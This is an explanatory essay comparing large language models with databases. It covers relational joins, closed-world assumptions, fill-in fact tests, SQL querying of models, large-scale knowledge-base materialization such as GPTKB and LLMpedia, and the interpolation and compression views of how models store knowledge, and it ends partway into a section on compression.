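# Large Language Models as Generative Knowledge Bases: What They Retrieve and What They Generate

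## What a database returns and what a language model returns

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers train it on a very large collection of writing, and it then answers questions, translates and writes code by producing a likely continuation of whatever a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Many people now use them to look things up, as people have long done with databases, and since 2019 researchers have argued over how similar the two are. A model holds no tables, but it answers factual questions, and many of its answers appear nowhere in the text it learned from. Databases also return things that nobody put into them, so this alone does not distinguish a model from a database.

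### Tables, queries and joins

Most databases keep their data in tables. The *Concepts* page of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. A table of cities might have one column for the city and one for its state, and one row might contain Dallas and Texas. A query is a request, in a formal language such as SQL, for the rows that meet some condition, for example every row with Texas in the state column.

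Codd (1970), in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, defined this arrangement mathematically. A table is a relation, meaning a set of tuples whose first elements all come from one set, whose second elements come from another, and so on. Since the table is a set, the order of its rows carries no information. Users can also search it by any column. Anyone who knows that a table of cities exists can ask which state Dallas is in or which cities are in Texas, and the same row helps answer both questions. Codd called this "symmetric exploitation" and complained that many systems of the time lacked it.

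A join is a query that combines rows from two tables. Suppose that one table holds the row (Dallas, Texas), for a city and its state, and that another holds (Texas, Austin), for a state and its capital. Someone asks for the capital of the state in which Dallas lies. No row contains both cities. The database compares the state column of the first table with the state column of the second, pairs up the rows that match, and gets (Dallas, Texas, Austin). In Codd's notation, for tables $R$ and $S$, this natural join is

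$$R*S = \{(a,b,c) : R(a,b) \wedge S(b,c)\}.$$

Striking out the middle column, an operation called projection, leaves (Dallas, Austin).

So the database has returned a row that nobody stored, which is normal. Codd noted that named relations are usually a very small part of those that a query can express. The AI researcher François Chollet remarks that one can retrieve more from a language model than one put in, and this is also true of a database with two tables of one row each.

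A database join does not estimate missing values. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* gives an example that combines weather readings with a table of city locations. The second table has no row for Hayward, so the join drops Hayward's reading from the result. A variant called an outer join keeps the reading and leaves the location blank. Neither version fills in a location typical of a Californian town.

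The person who writes the query still has to choose the right rule. Codd described a mistake he called the connection trap, and a sample table from the same paper shows how it works. In that table, supplier 1 ships part 3 to project 5, and supplier 2 ships part 3 to project 7. A query that links supplier 1 to part 3, and part 3 to every project that uses it, returns projects 5 and 7, even though supplier 1 ships nothing to project 7. The query finds projects that use a part supplier 1 ships, whoever they get it from, which isn't the same as finding the projects it supplies. The Dallas query avoids the trap because "the capital of the state in which Dallas lies" means exactly what the join computes.

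### What a database guarantees

For facts about the world at large, engineers often prefer a knowledge base, an explicit collection of facts that anyone with access can inspect. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a finite set of positive statements, each a triple of subject, relation and object. (Austin, capital of, Texas) and (Dallas, located in, Texas) are both triples, and they can be joined in the same way as the tables. Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers edit, has more than 100 million items.

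A database lookup is exact. The same query on the same records returns the same rows, and a record is either there or not. In *Knowledge Bases and Language Models*, Suchanek and Luu imagine an aircraft maker that replaces its parts database with a language model. Each part either is or isn't on the aircraft, but the model would give only a probability. Modern airliners have millions of parts, so even if the model gave each one a 99% probability of being on the aircraft, thousands could be missing.

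A query also returns every matching row, so the result is complete relative to the records, though it may not be complete relative to the world. Razniewski and colleagues write $K$ for a knowledge base and $K^i$ for an ideal one that contains every true statement in its domain. For a selection condition $\sigma$, such as "all citizenships of Marie Curie", $K$ is complete when $\sigma(K) = \sigma(K^i)$. The small knowledge base in their running example lists Curie as a citizen of Poland and omits Russia and France, so the query returns every matching record but only one of her three citizenships.

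Many databases follow the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) set out in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under this rule, a statement counts as false if it neither appears in the records nor follows from them. If an airline's database lists all its flights, a traveler who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse can rightly conclude that it doesn't fly there. Reiter's other example has four teachers and a list of who teaches whom, with two of them teaching student B. Asked who does not teach B, a strictly logical system returns nobody, because a missing row doesn't prove that a teacher does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns the other two teachers, as one would expect. The rule has to exempt statements that follow from the records, because otherwise the pair (Dallas, Austin), which can be derived but isn't stored, would count as false.

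The closed-world assumption, under which a missing statement is false, "presumes total knowledge about the domain", in Reiter's words. That is reasonable for an airline's own timetable but not for a list of everything true about physicists. Most web-scale knowledge bases therefore use the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is unknown. If the records don't list Curie as an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer to whether she was one is no, and the open-world answer is unknown.

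Databases can also keep provenance, a record of where a fact came from. For a stored fact, this may be a reference to a document or to the person who entered it. A row produced by joining tables can be traced to a "witness", a set of stored records sufficient to ensure that the row appears in the output. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives the example of a travel site with one table of agencies and another of tours, and a query for the phone numbers of agencies that run boat tours. The output row for an agency called HarborCruz has a witness made up of the agency's entry and its boat tour. Another agency, BayTours, runs two boat tours, so its output row has two witnesses. Similarly, the witness for (Dallas, Austin) is the Dallas row together with the Texas row. Not every database keeps references to outside sources, but for queries of this kind software can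 work out the witnesses from the query and the records.

Correcting a database is equally direct. A user can insert, delete or alter a row, and Suchanek and Luu point out that altering one takes a single UPDATE command. If a user deletes the row that places Dallas in Texas, the next run of the join no longer returns Austin unless some other record supports it.

### What a language model returns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The course notes *Introduction to Large Language Models* write this as $P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$, the probability of token $w_n$ given the tokens before it.

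The model calculates the probabilities from the input using numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the model passages of real text and compares each predicted distribution with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is $-\log p$, where $p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This penalty is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and very large when $p$ is near 0. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) explains that the program averages the errors over a batch of passages before each adjustment, because corrections from single passages would make the weights fluctuate.

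During training, a sentence about Austin being the capital of Texas changes many of a language model's weights by tiny amounts, and millions of other sentences change the same weights. There is no separate row for Dallas, as there could be in a database. After training, only the weights remain, and the model answers without going back to the text.

To get an answer, a user supplies a prompt. The model computes a distribution over the next token, and the software around it picks one, either the most probable or one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $w_1, \ldots, w_k$ to a prompt $q$ is the product of the steps:

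$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_k \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(w_t \mid q, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}).$$

If the choice is random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) contrasts database lookups with language model predictions, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. For the prompt "Alan Turing was born in", GPT-3 gave London a probability of 83%. London is correct, but the figure is the probability that the word comes next in the text, and some of the other 17% may well belong to continuations that are also true, such as "1912". For the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the model gave France 67%, Canada 26% and the United States a very low score, though LeCun is a citizen of France and the United States. Wikidata listed only his French citizenship, which was incomplete but correct.

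Alan Turing never married, and Wikidata records this explicitly by listing "no value" for his spouse. For the prompt "Alan Turing married", GPT-3's top continuation was "Sara Lavington", at 21%. Some continuation always has to rank first, and nearly all the likely ones for this prompt are names. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly or decline to answer, but they still produce every response, including refusals, by predicting likely continuations.

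### Parametric knowledge and retrieved context

A language model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights (also called parameters) alone, with no document supplied. The model has no equivalent of a database's UPDATE command for correcting this knowledge. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that it can be incomplete or out of date, and that correcting it by retraining is expensive.

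The usual remedy is to add relevant text to the prompt. A search program fetches documents related to the question and places them before it as retrieved context. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey, treats this text separately from information that users put in the prompt themselves. The distinction is useful to whoever builds the system, but once fetched documents are in the prompt, they are part of the model's current context like any other text there, as *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. They don't change the model's weights, so the system has to supply the knowledge again with every query. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) compares the resources this takes with those needed to train the knowledge into the model.

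One answer can draw on both the prompt and the model's weights. Suppose the prompt includes a page that places Dallas in Texas but doesn't mention Austin, and the user asks for the capital of the state Dallas is in. If the model answers "Austin", the fact that Austin is the capital came from its weights. To measure the split, *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses a behavioral definition that counts whatever the supplied text entails as contextual knowledge and everything else in the output as parametric. Researchers can apply this definition without looking inside the model, but it doesn't separate learned facts from inventions, which is the most important distinction for a comparison with databases.

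### Stored, derived and unsupported answers

The Dallas example supplies a better division, with the training text in place of the tables. A stored answer is one that the training text states. If a page gives Austin as the capital of Texas, "Austin" is a stored answer to the question of what the capital of Texas is. A derived answer is one that the training text implies but does not state. If one page places Dallas in Texas and another gives Austin as the capital of Texas, but no page names the capital of the state that contains Dallas in those terms, "Austin" is a derived answer to the question of what that state's capital is, like the joined row. An unsupported answer is neither stated nor implied. "Houston" would be an unsupported answer to either question, unless a page wrongly named it as the capital.

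An unsupported answer can be true. If the training text mentions a minor French physicist but never gives a birthplace, a model might answer "Paris" because so many French scientists in the text were born there, and it may well be right. A database with the same gap returns an empty result. A stored answer is false if the page it came from was wrong, and anything derived from that page may also be false. Hallucination, the common word for a false statement that a model presents as fact, therefore doesn't mean the same thing as an unsupported answer.

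The division is hard to apply. Training collections are enormous and their owners seldom let others search them, so it is often impossible to show that an answer was absent. "Follows from" is also much vaguer for prose than for tables. Codd could list the permitted operations, such as projection and natural join, and call a relation derivable if some fixed sequence of them always yields it. Nobody has drawn up such a list for ordinary text. If enough steps of deduction are allowed, every provable theorem follows from axioms printed in a textbook, which would put a new proof in the same class as the answer about Dallas. The division also doesn't address how a model gets from Dallas to Austin internally.

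Researchers have described language models as knowledge bases, as stores that interpolate (produce outputs lying between the examples they have learned), as systems that compute their answers, and as readers of records stored elsewhere. These descriptions differ on how much the weights hold, why a model can fail to produce a fact it has learned, where unsupported answers come from, and what happens when supplied text contradicts the weights. They also differ on whether the weights contain copies of the training text and how to tell a recalled solution from a new one.

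## The model as a knowledge base: fill-in tests, SQL queries and full listings

The argument for calling a language model a knowledge base is that people can use it as one. They can look up single facts in it, run SQL queries against it, and have it write out its claims about millions of subjects. Researchers have built systems that do each of these and have checked much of the output.

### Triples as fill-in sentences

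*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether language models could complete facts taken from existing knowledge bases. The models were small by present standards. The best, Google's BERT-large, has 340 million weights. It was trained to fill in hidden words in English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap.

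The team called the test LAMA, for Language Model Analysis. They wrote a template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for place of birth. To test the triple (Dante, born in, Florence), a program fills in Dante as the subject and leaves the object blank. The model then ranks about 21,000 single words for the blank, and its answer counts as correct if Florence comes first. When a relation allows several correct objects, the program removes the others from the ranking so that they can't lower the rank of the one it is testing.

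Most of the facts came from Wikidata, which supplied 34,039 triples across 41 relations. BERT-large ranked the right word first for 32.3% of them, averaged over relations, and in its top ten for about 60%. Its first choice was right for 74.5% of facts in one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", but only 24.3% in many-to-many relations. For dates of birth, it was right only 1.4% of the time.

BERT-large's score of 32.3% is close to what the usual method achieved. Engineers usually fill knowledge bases from text with software that finds names, works out which person or place each name refers to, and extracts the relation between them. Petroni and colleagues gave one such extractor the sentences that state the test facts, along with a generous name-matching tool that let it return the right object even if it had attached the relation to the wrong subject. The extractor scored 33.8%. On a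 smaller set of facts about births and deaths from Wikipedia, BERT-large scored 10.5% and the extractor 7.6%.

BERT reached that level without anyone designing a schema (the list of permitted tables or relations) or labeling examples by hand. Users could also ask it about any relation that fits into a sentence, whereas an extractor handles only the relations its makers trained it on. Petroni and colleagues therefore suggested that models trained on ever more text might replace knowledge bases extracted from text.

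### How much of the score was guessing

Given the test sentence "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in …", BERT-large ranked Rome narrowly ahead of Florence, the correct answer, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Someone who had never heard of Conti could have guessed those cities from his name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT Is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, argued that much of the LAMA score came from such guesses, such as assuming that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. When they removed the facts that could be guessed from names, BERT's precision dropped sharply. Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, also blamed the templates, concluding that most of the performance of models like BERT came from prompts that happened to suit the answers common in the test data.

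Petroni and colleagues' LAMA tests included a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for the relation. It scored 22.0% on the Wikidata facts, about ten points below BERT-large's 32.3%. On many-to-many relations, the gap was just over two points.

A correct guess of this sort is an unsupported answer that happens to be true, and LAMA scores it the same as a stored one. This is awkward for the knowledge-base view, because the purpose of a lookup is to find out something one couldn't have guessed.

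Petroni and colleagues argued in the original paper that hand-written templates measure a lower bound on what a model has stored, since a different wording sometimes brings out a fact that the first one missed. They compared this to a database that files a relation under "works-for" and returns nothing to a user who types "is-working-for". Jiang and colleagues (2020) then searched for better prompts automatically in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, as did others after them. But the lower-bound argument only covers facts that a model fails to produce because of the wording. The score isn't a strict lower bound, because lucky guesses raise it.

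Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) dropped the fill-in format in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They trained models further on ordinary questions and answers, then tested them with no documents to consult, a setting called closed-book question answering. Larger models were more accurate, and the results were competitive with systems that search an outside source for answers. This supported the knowledge-base view more strongly than LAMA had, because people might really ask these questions and the answers could be several words long.

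### SQL with the model as the storage layer

A question in English gets an answer in English, which other software can't easily use. *Querying Large Language Models with SQL* (Saeed, De Cao and Papotti, 2023) presents Galois, a system that accepts SQL and returns a table. The user supplies the query and the names of the tables and columns, and the model supplies the rows.

A database doesn't execute SQL as written. A planner first turns the query into a tree of small operations, such as reading a table, filtering it or joining it to another. Galois takes this plan from DuckDB, an ordinary database program, and replaces every operation that would read stored data with prompts. Suppose someone wants the big American cities and the capital of the state each lies in:

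```sql
SELECT c.name, s.capital
FROM city c, state s
WHERE c.state = s.name AND c.population > 1000000
```

Galois would handle this roughly as follows.

1. It asks the model for names of cities, then asks for more, and stops when a prompt brings nothing new. It does the same for states. The name serves as the key, the column that identifies a row.
2. For each city name, it fills in a template and asks whether that city has more than a million people. It drops the cities for which the answer is no.
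3. The join needs each city's state, which nobody has fetched yet, so Galois asks for it city by city. It asks for the capital of each state in the same way.
4. A cleaning step turns the replies into cell values, for example by rewriting "1k" as 1000.
5. Ordinary Python code matches the two tables and returns the result.

The model supplies facts, and conventional code does the matching, counting and averaging, which the models of 2023 did poorly. The plan also breaks a complicated request into questions simple enough for a model to answer. With OpenAI's GPT-3, one query took about 110 prompts and 20 seconds.

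Saeed and colleagues ran 46 queries from Spider, a collection of databases with matching SQL queries and English questions. They kept only queries on general subjects, such as geography and airports, that they thought a model could answer. They compared each cell of the output with the real database, allowing an error of up to 5% in numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct cells for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo).

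| Method | All queries | Selections | Aggregates | Joins only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galois | 50 | 80 | 29 | 0 |
| The same question in English | 44 | 71 | 20 | 8 |
| English, with a worked example of step-by-step reasoning | 41 | 71 | 13 | 0 |

For simple selections, the model was usable as a table, and querying it through SQL got more from it than asking directly. Joins failed completely. Saeed and colleagues traced the failures to inconsistent formats. One prompt would return "IT" as Italy's country code and another would return "ITA". Both are correct, but a join compares characters and treats them as different countries, and nothing ensures that a model writes a value the same way in two separate replies. For joins, asking in plain English got 8% of the cells right, perhaps because the model never had to match one list against another.

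The results also had missing rows. Saeed and colleagues scored the size of each result with

$$1 - f, \qquad f = \frac{2|R_D|}{|R_D| + |R_M|},$$

where $R_D$ is the correct table and $R_M$ the one Galois returned. ChatGPT averaged −19.5%, and the two smallest models −43.7% and −47.4%. These figures understate the loss. A query that returns one row out of three scores −50%, and one that scores −19.5% is missing about a third of its rows. GPT-3 came out at +1.0%, but surpluses on some queries can cancel shortfalls on others in that average. For some queries, the missing entries were the less popular ones.

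Newer models would surely get more of the cells right. It is less clear that they would fix the joins, which depend on separate replies giving values in the same form. Saeed and colleagues listed two related problems they had not solved. The same SQL script gives different results on different models, and two logically equivalent queries are not guaranteed to return the same table from one model, though they should.

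Much later work on SQL and language models takes rows from real tables and uses the model only to process them. *Research Challenges in Relational Database Management Systems for LLM Queries* describes how Databricks, Amazon Redshift and pgAI let users call a model from inside an SQL statement. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) translates English questions into queries that mix such calls with normal operations. In *Factorized and Vectorized Execution* (2026), an example query joins papers that cite one another and passes each matching set to a model, which picks out the technical terms the papers share. This approach avoids the problem of missing rows and keys, but it no longer treats the model's weights as the database.

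### Writing the contents out

LAMA and Galois can only reveal what someone thinks to ask about. Materialization tries to avoid this limit by prompting a model repeatedly until it has written out its parametric knowledge as an explicit knowledge base. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* and called the result GPTKB.

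Hu and colleagues started from one entity, Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who in 1945 imagined a machine for linking documents. Their program prompted the model for triples about Bush, with instructions to return more for famous subjects than for obscure ones and none for unfamiliar ones. The objects returned included MIT, where Bush worked, and Everett, Massachusetts, where he was born. The program then used the model to identify which objects were named entities, and each of those became a new subject. Alan Turing appeared after two steps and Kyoto after three. Hu and colleagues stopped at a depth of ten, by which point the program had queried the model on 5.8 million entities and received triples for 2.9 million.

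The raw output was inconsistent because each prompt ran separately. It contained 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". A consolidation step merged rare names into more common ones with similar meanings, leaving 567,000 relations. It also cut the number of classes (types such as "film" or "company") from 103,000 to 4,715. Another step looked for duplicate entries for people by comparing those with the same date of birth.

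The knowledge base had 101 million triples. It took 27 hours to build and cost $3,500, including trial runs. Hu and colleagues put this at about a hundredth of a cent per correct triple, compared with earlier estimates of $2 to $6 for knowledge bases written by hand. About 70% of the subjects sampled had no match in Wikidata, and the knowledge base covered relations that Wikidata doesn't model, such as people's hobbies. Its scale is a strong argument for the knowledge-base view, provided that the triples are true.

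Hu and colleagues searched the web for 1,000 of the triples and had a second model judge whether the results supported each one. It rated 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. "Plausible" means that the results neither confirmed the triple nor counted against it, so the check could not establish whether most of the triples were true. The model that generated the triples had plainly invented some entities, such as a series of fictional characters named "Officer K.I.T.T. XV", "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI" and so on. In a smaller trial, web results supported 78% of triples from the stronger GPT-4o and 38% of those from GPT-4o-mini, but a full run with GPT-4o would have cost an estimated $825,000.

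A year later, the price had fallen enough to repeat the exercise with a frontier model. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extracted 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities from GPT-4.1, which took 18 days and cost $14,136. The automatic check rated 75.5% of the triples true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false, and a manual check of 100 triples found 75% true and 14% false. The share rated true rose from 31% to 75.5% partly because the model was better, but the two audits are hard to compare. The false share nearly tripled while the plausible share fell sharply, so the second audit must have rated many triples true or false that were of a kind the first rated only plausible.

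Once the triples are in a file, anyone can use SPARQL, a query language for triples, to search, count, filter and join them exactly. A normal database answers these queries without the model. Whether the file accurately represents the model depends on whether a second run would produce the same file.

### Running the listing twice

Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs it returned about 21 triples, and in 32 it returned about 38. Those 52 runs produced 79 different triples in all, though some differed only in wording.

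Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated whole listings to test whether the process eventually runs out of new entities and whether repeated runs produce the same results. To keep the listings affordable, they confined each one to a single topic: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40 index of German companies. They ran each topic ten times on GPT-4.1-mini. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should choose its most probable token every time.

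All thirty runs ended by themselves. The Babylon listings took about three hours and averaged 1,670 entities, and the size varied by only about 12% from run to run. The contents varied much more. Giordano and Razniewski compared the entity names from each pair of runs, $A$ and $B$, by the Jaccard similarity

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For Babylon it averaged 0.33. Two lists of equal length with that score share about half their names.

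Giordano and Razniewski's conclusion that the knowledge is consistent but variably expressed seems too generous. Counting near-synonyms as matches (so that "Marduk Temple" can match "Temple of Marduk") raises the share of entities with a match in the other list to only 58.3%. In the first two Babylon runs, 1,060 entities from run 1 had no exact match in run 2. Only 152 of those had a near-synonym there, and the rest were absent. When they examined 20 of the missing entities, they found that run 2 had usually never produced the entity that led to them. Two of the ten runs listed the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, and the other eight listed nothing about it.

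A listing records one route through the model, so an entity's absence from it doesn't show that the model would have failed to answer a question about it. The overlap is higher for well-known entities. The similarity was 0.51 for the quarter of Babylon entities with the most entries in Wikidata and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata.

Starting from a different seed, such as the Hanging Gardens or a minor goddess, didn't affect the overlap, and neither did raising the temperature to 1. The prompt's language had a large effect. Turkish prompts yielded 412 entities, while Italian prompts had yielded 11,759 when Giordano and Razniewski stopped the run after 96 hours. The German and French runs also failed to finish. The Italian run kept producing slight variants of earlier entities, such as the government of Elam and then the government of Elam during the Babylonian period. The study didn't vary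 the prompt's wording within a language, so the effect of wording is still unknown.

Changing the model could also prevent a run from ending. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 finished Babylon in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout was still running after four days, with 2.5 million triples, many of them invented or off topic (it had reached the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947). A model that finished once may not finish again. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on Babylon with their older method and had to stop it after six hours. It had produced 53,136 triples, compared with about 5,700 in the earlier study. Differences in set-up may explain this, but a database user wouldn't expect the number of rows to depend on them.

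One remedy is to run the listing several times and keep what recurs. Giordano and Razniewski's published versions keep only triples that appear in at least three of the ten runs. The repeated runs take more computing, and the filter discards whatever the model produces only occasionally.

### An encyclopedia from the weights

Most people read a model's output as prose, and prose can have faults that a list of triples wouldn't show. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) therefore had models write encyclopedia articles for *LLMpedia*, again starting from Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way, with no access to documents.

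Saeed and Razniewski checked a random sample of 1,000 subjects, 567 of which had a Wikipedia article. For each of the 567, a program drew up to ten separate claims from the model's article, fetched the Wikipedia page using only the subject's name, and had another model label each claim. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 30.5%. (The abstract first posted in March 2026 gave the supported share as 74.7%, and the current version replaces that figure.) For the subjects of the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles, which are much more familiar, the supported share was 86.0%.

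The remaining 433 subjects had no Wikipedia article. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 other reference sites, government pages and news agencies, and found usable material for 311 of them. This material supported 57.6% of the claims about those subjects and contradicted 0.6%. Both percentages exclude the last 122 subjects, more than a tenth of the sample, because there was nothing to check their articles against.

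How accurate the model appears depends on how one interprets claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Saeed and Razniewski point out that the share of supported claims falls from 84.6% two links away from Bush to 56.0% six links away, while the share of contradicted claims stays at about 1%. They infer that the model isn't making more false statements about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover all of the model's knowledge. This is sometimes right. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the Wikipedia page supported four of the ten claims and didn't address the other six, five of which the other sites supported.

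No page is likely to contradict a false claim about an obscure subject. If a model invented a birthplace for a forgotten chemist, the claim would get the same label as a true birthplace that nobody had put online. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) accept that the unverified claims may be knowledge or plausible hallucination, and that they can't tell which from the evidence. That is the safer reading, but it weakens their comparison with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which leading models score above 90%. Every exam question has a known answer, so the 21-point gap partly reflects how much Wikipedia leaves out.

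The three models in the study also wrote about different subjects. Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 articles from GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, all with the same starting point. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three.

### Keys, joins and complete answers

These systems reproduce lookup, filtering and, after materialization, any query SPARQL can express. But the model itself doesn't supply a fixed set of records for those operations to work on, and the first sign of this is in the keys.

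The original GPTKB had separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe". Three of them gave the river's length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. LLMpedia makes the opposite error if two places are both written simply as "Dresden", because it merges them before any check can distinguish them. A database avoids both errors by giving each thing its own identifier, but the model has no such identifiers.

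*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives every entity a number and a short description. When a triple mentions Munich, the program shows the model the triple and the descriptions of similar entries, and the model classifies Munich as the city, the 2005 film or something new. Human checkers found that 98% of the merges between identical names were right, and 91% of those between different names. The result is smaller, at 38.4 million triples, and appears much more accurate, with human checkers rating 94.5% of a sample of 200 true. Some of that gain comes from the descriptions making entries easier to judge. When the automatic judge couldn't see them, the share it rated true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%. The merging was less reliable on narrower topics (78% right in a small sample from GPTKB Studio), and it took about eight times as many calls to the model per triple.

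Joins run correctly on a materialized file, but they compound its errors. If 75.5% of triples are true, as in the GPT-4.1 run, and errors are independent, then both triples in a two-triple join are true only 57% of the time. The file also restores the freedom to search by any column, which Codd wanted from a table. In the first GPTKB, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples had a matching triple with the spouses reversed, but a query can still find a marriage from either partner if the model listed it under one of them.

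Completeness is the largest gap between a language model and a database. A database returns every matching row, and under the closed-world assumption an empty result means the fact is false. An empty result from GPTKB might mean that the fact is false, that the model never had it, or that this run didn't reach it. Galois stops prompting when the model returns no new names, which doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

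Materialized files keep a different kind of provenance from the kind database curators mean. For each fact in GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues record the chain of entities that led to it from the seed and the prompts that settled which entity it was about. This record shows how the fact got into the file, but not which page the model learned it from, or whether there was one. Anyone with a copy of the file can delete a false triple, but doing so doesn't make the model any less likely to produce it in the next run.

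## The model as a store that interpolates between its entries

GPTKB listed the river Elbe under five slightly different names, and BERT's five highest-ranked birthplaces for Francesco Bartolomeo Conti were all Italian cities. A space in which similar things lie close together might produce such results, whereas a table of separate records wouldn't. In October 2023, François Chollet proposed that a language model is a database organized as such a space. Earlier that year, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang had also described a store without separate entries when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry compressed image.

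### Arithmetic with words

Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* starts with word2vec, a program that Mikolov and colleagues built at Google in 2013. Word2vec gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with many dimensions. Training adjusts the vectors so that words that often occur together end up closer together than words that rarely do.

Nobody trained word2vec to calculate with meanings, but it turned out that

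$$V(\text{king}) - V(\text{man}) + V(\text{woman}) \approx V(\text{queen}).$$

In an invented example with two-number vectors, if man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3) and king at (4, 1), then king minus man plus woman is (4, 3). If queen is at (4.1, 2.8), it is the nearest word. The step from man to woman, here (0, 2), acts as a "gender vector" that moves other male nouns close to their female counterparts. Other vectors turn singulars into plurals, or wild animals into the most similar pets.

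Chollet argues that large language models do the same thing on a larger scale. Their central mechanism, self-attention, replaces each token's vector with a mixture of the vectors around it, weighted toward those that are already close. A model repeats this through dozens of layers, each producing a new space from the last. In these spaces, he writes, a small movement changes the meaning only slightly, and a point halfway between two others has an intermediate meaning.

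### A database of facts and programs

Chollet describes a model of this kind as storing its data as a continuous space, or "a curve". A user can move along the curve to related points, or to points between two things the model learned. This is why he says that a user can retrieve more than was put in, though some of it will be inaccurate or meaningless.

The model also stores procedures, which Chollet thinks may be most of what it contains. Word2vec's gender vector was a very simple procedure that only added a fixed step. A large model can learn far more complicated functions that map points in the space to other points. Chollet calls these functions vector programs, though they aren't lists of instructions like a Python script. The model picks up millions of them as a by-product of learning to predict text.

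His example is a prompt that asks the model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare. The words "rewrite this in the style of" are the program key, which picks out a place in the store. "Shakespeare" and the poem are the inputs, and the program returns the rewritten poem. An SQL query similarly names a table and a condition, but a misspelled table name produces an error, whereas any prompt picks out some place in the store.

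On Chollet's view, this is why rewording a prompt matters. "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of" leads to a place near the first one, where the program behaves similarly but not identically. There are thousands of such variants, and the first one a user types may not be the best, so writing prompts becomes a search. Chollet also takes this as evidence against understanding, because "rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same information about the task, and a system that understood the request shouldn't need the search. That conclusion seems hasty, since people also do a job differently when the instructions are worded differently.

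Chollet calls the analogy "only a mental model" and recommends keeping several. According to The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program*, he describes the programs as a by-product of language compression, which is also the starting point of Chiang's account.

### A photocopier that changed the numbers

In 2013, a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters. On the copy, all three rooms were labeled 14.13. Chiang (2023) explains in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* that the Xerox copier scanned the page and compressed the image before printing it. When regions looked alike, the copier stored only one of them to save space, and it had treated the three labels as alike.

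Lossy compression permanently discards some of the original. When a lossy image program restores a missing pixel, it averages the pixels nearby. Chiang suggests that ChatGPT does something similar with text. In his example, when ChatGPT is asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it takes two points in "lexical space" and writes the text that would lie between them.

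Hallucinations are then compression artifacts, like the copier's wrong areas. They are hard to spot for the same reason, since the copier printed sharp, readable numbers. Chiang imagines squeezing the whole web into a hundredth of its size, after which one should expect much of what comes out to be made up. (The ratio belongs to the thought experiment. Researchers have since measured how much weights can hold, and courts have taken up the JPEG comparison in copyright cases.)

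Where a database would leave a blank, a lossy decoder fills the gap from whatever lies nearby.

### How many bits a word costs

Chiang's comparison is informal, but prediction and compression are connected by an exact result, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, set out and tested. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, the ideal code for that token has a length of

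$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}.$$

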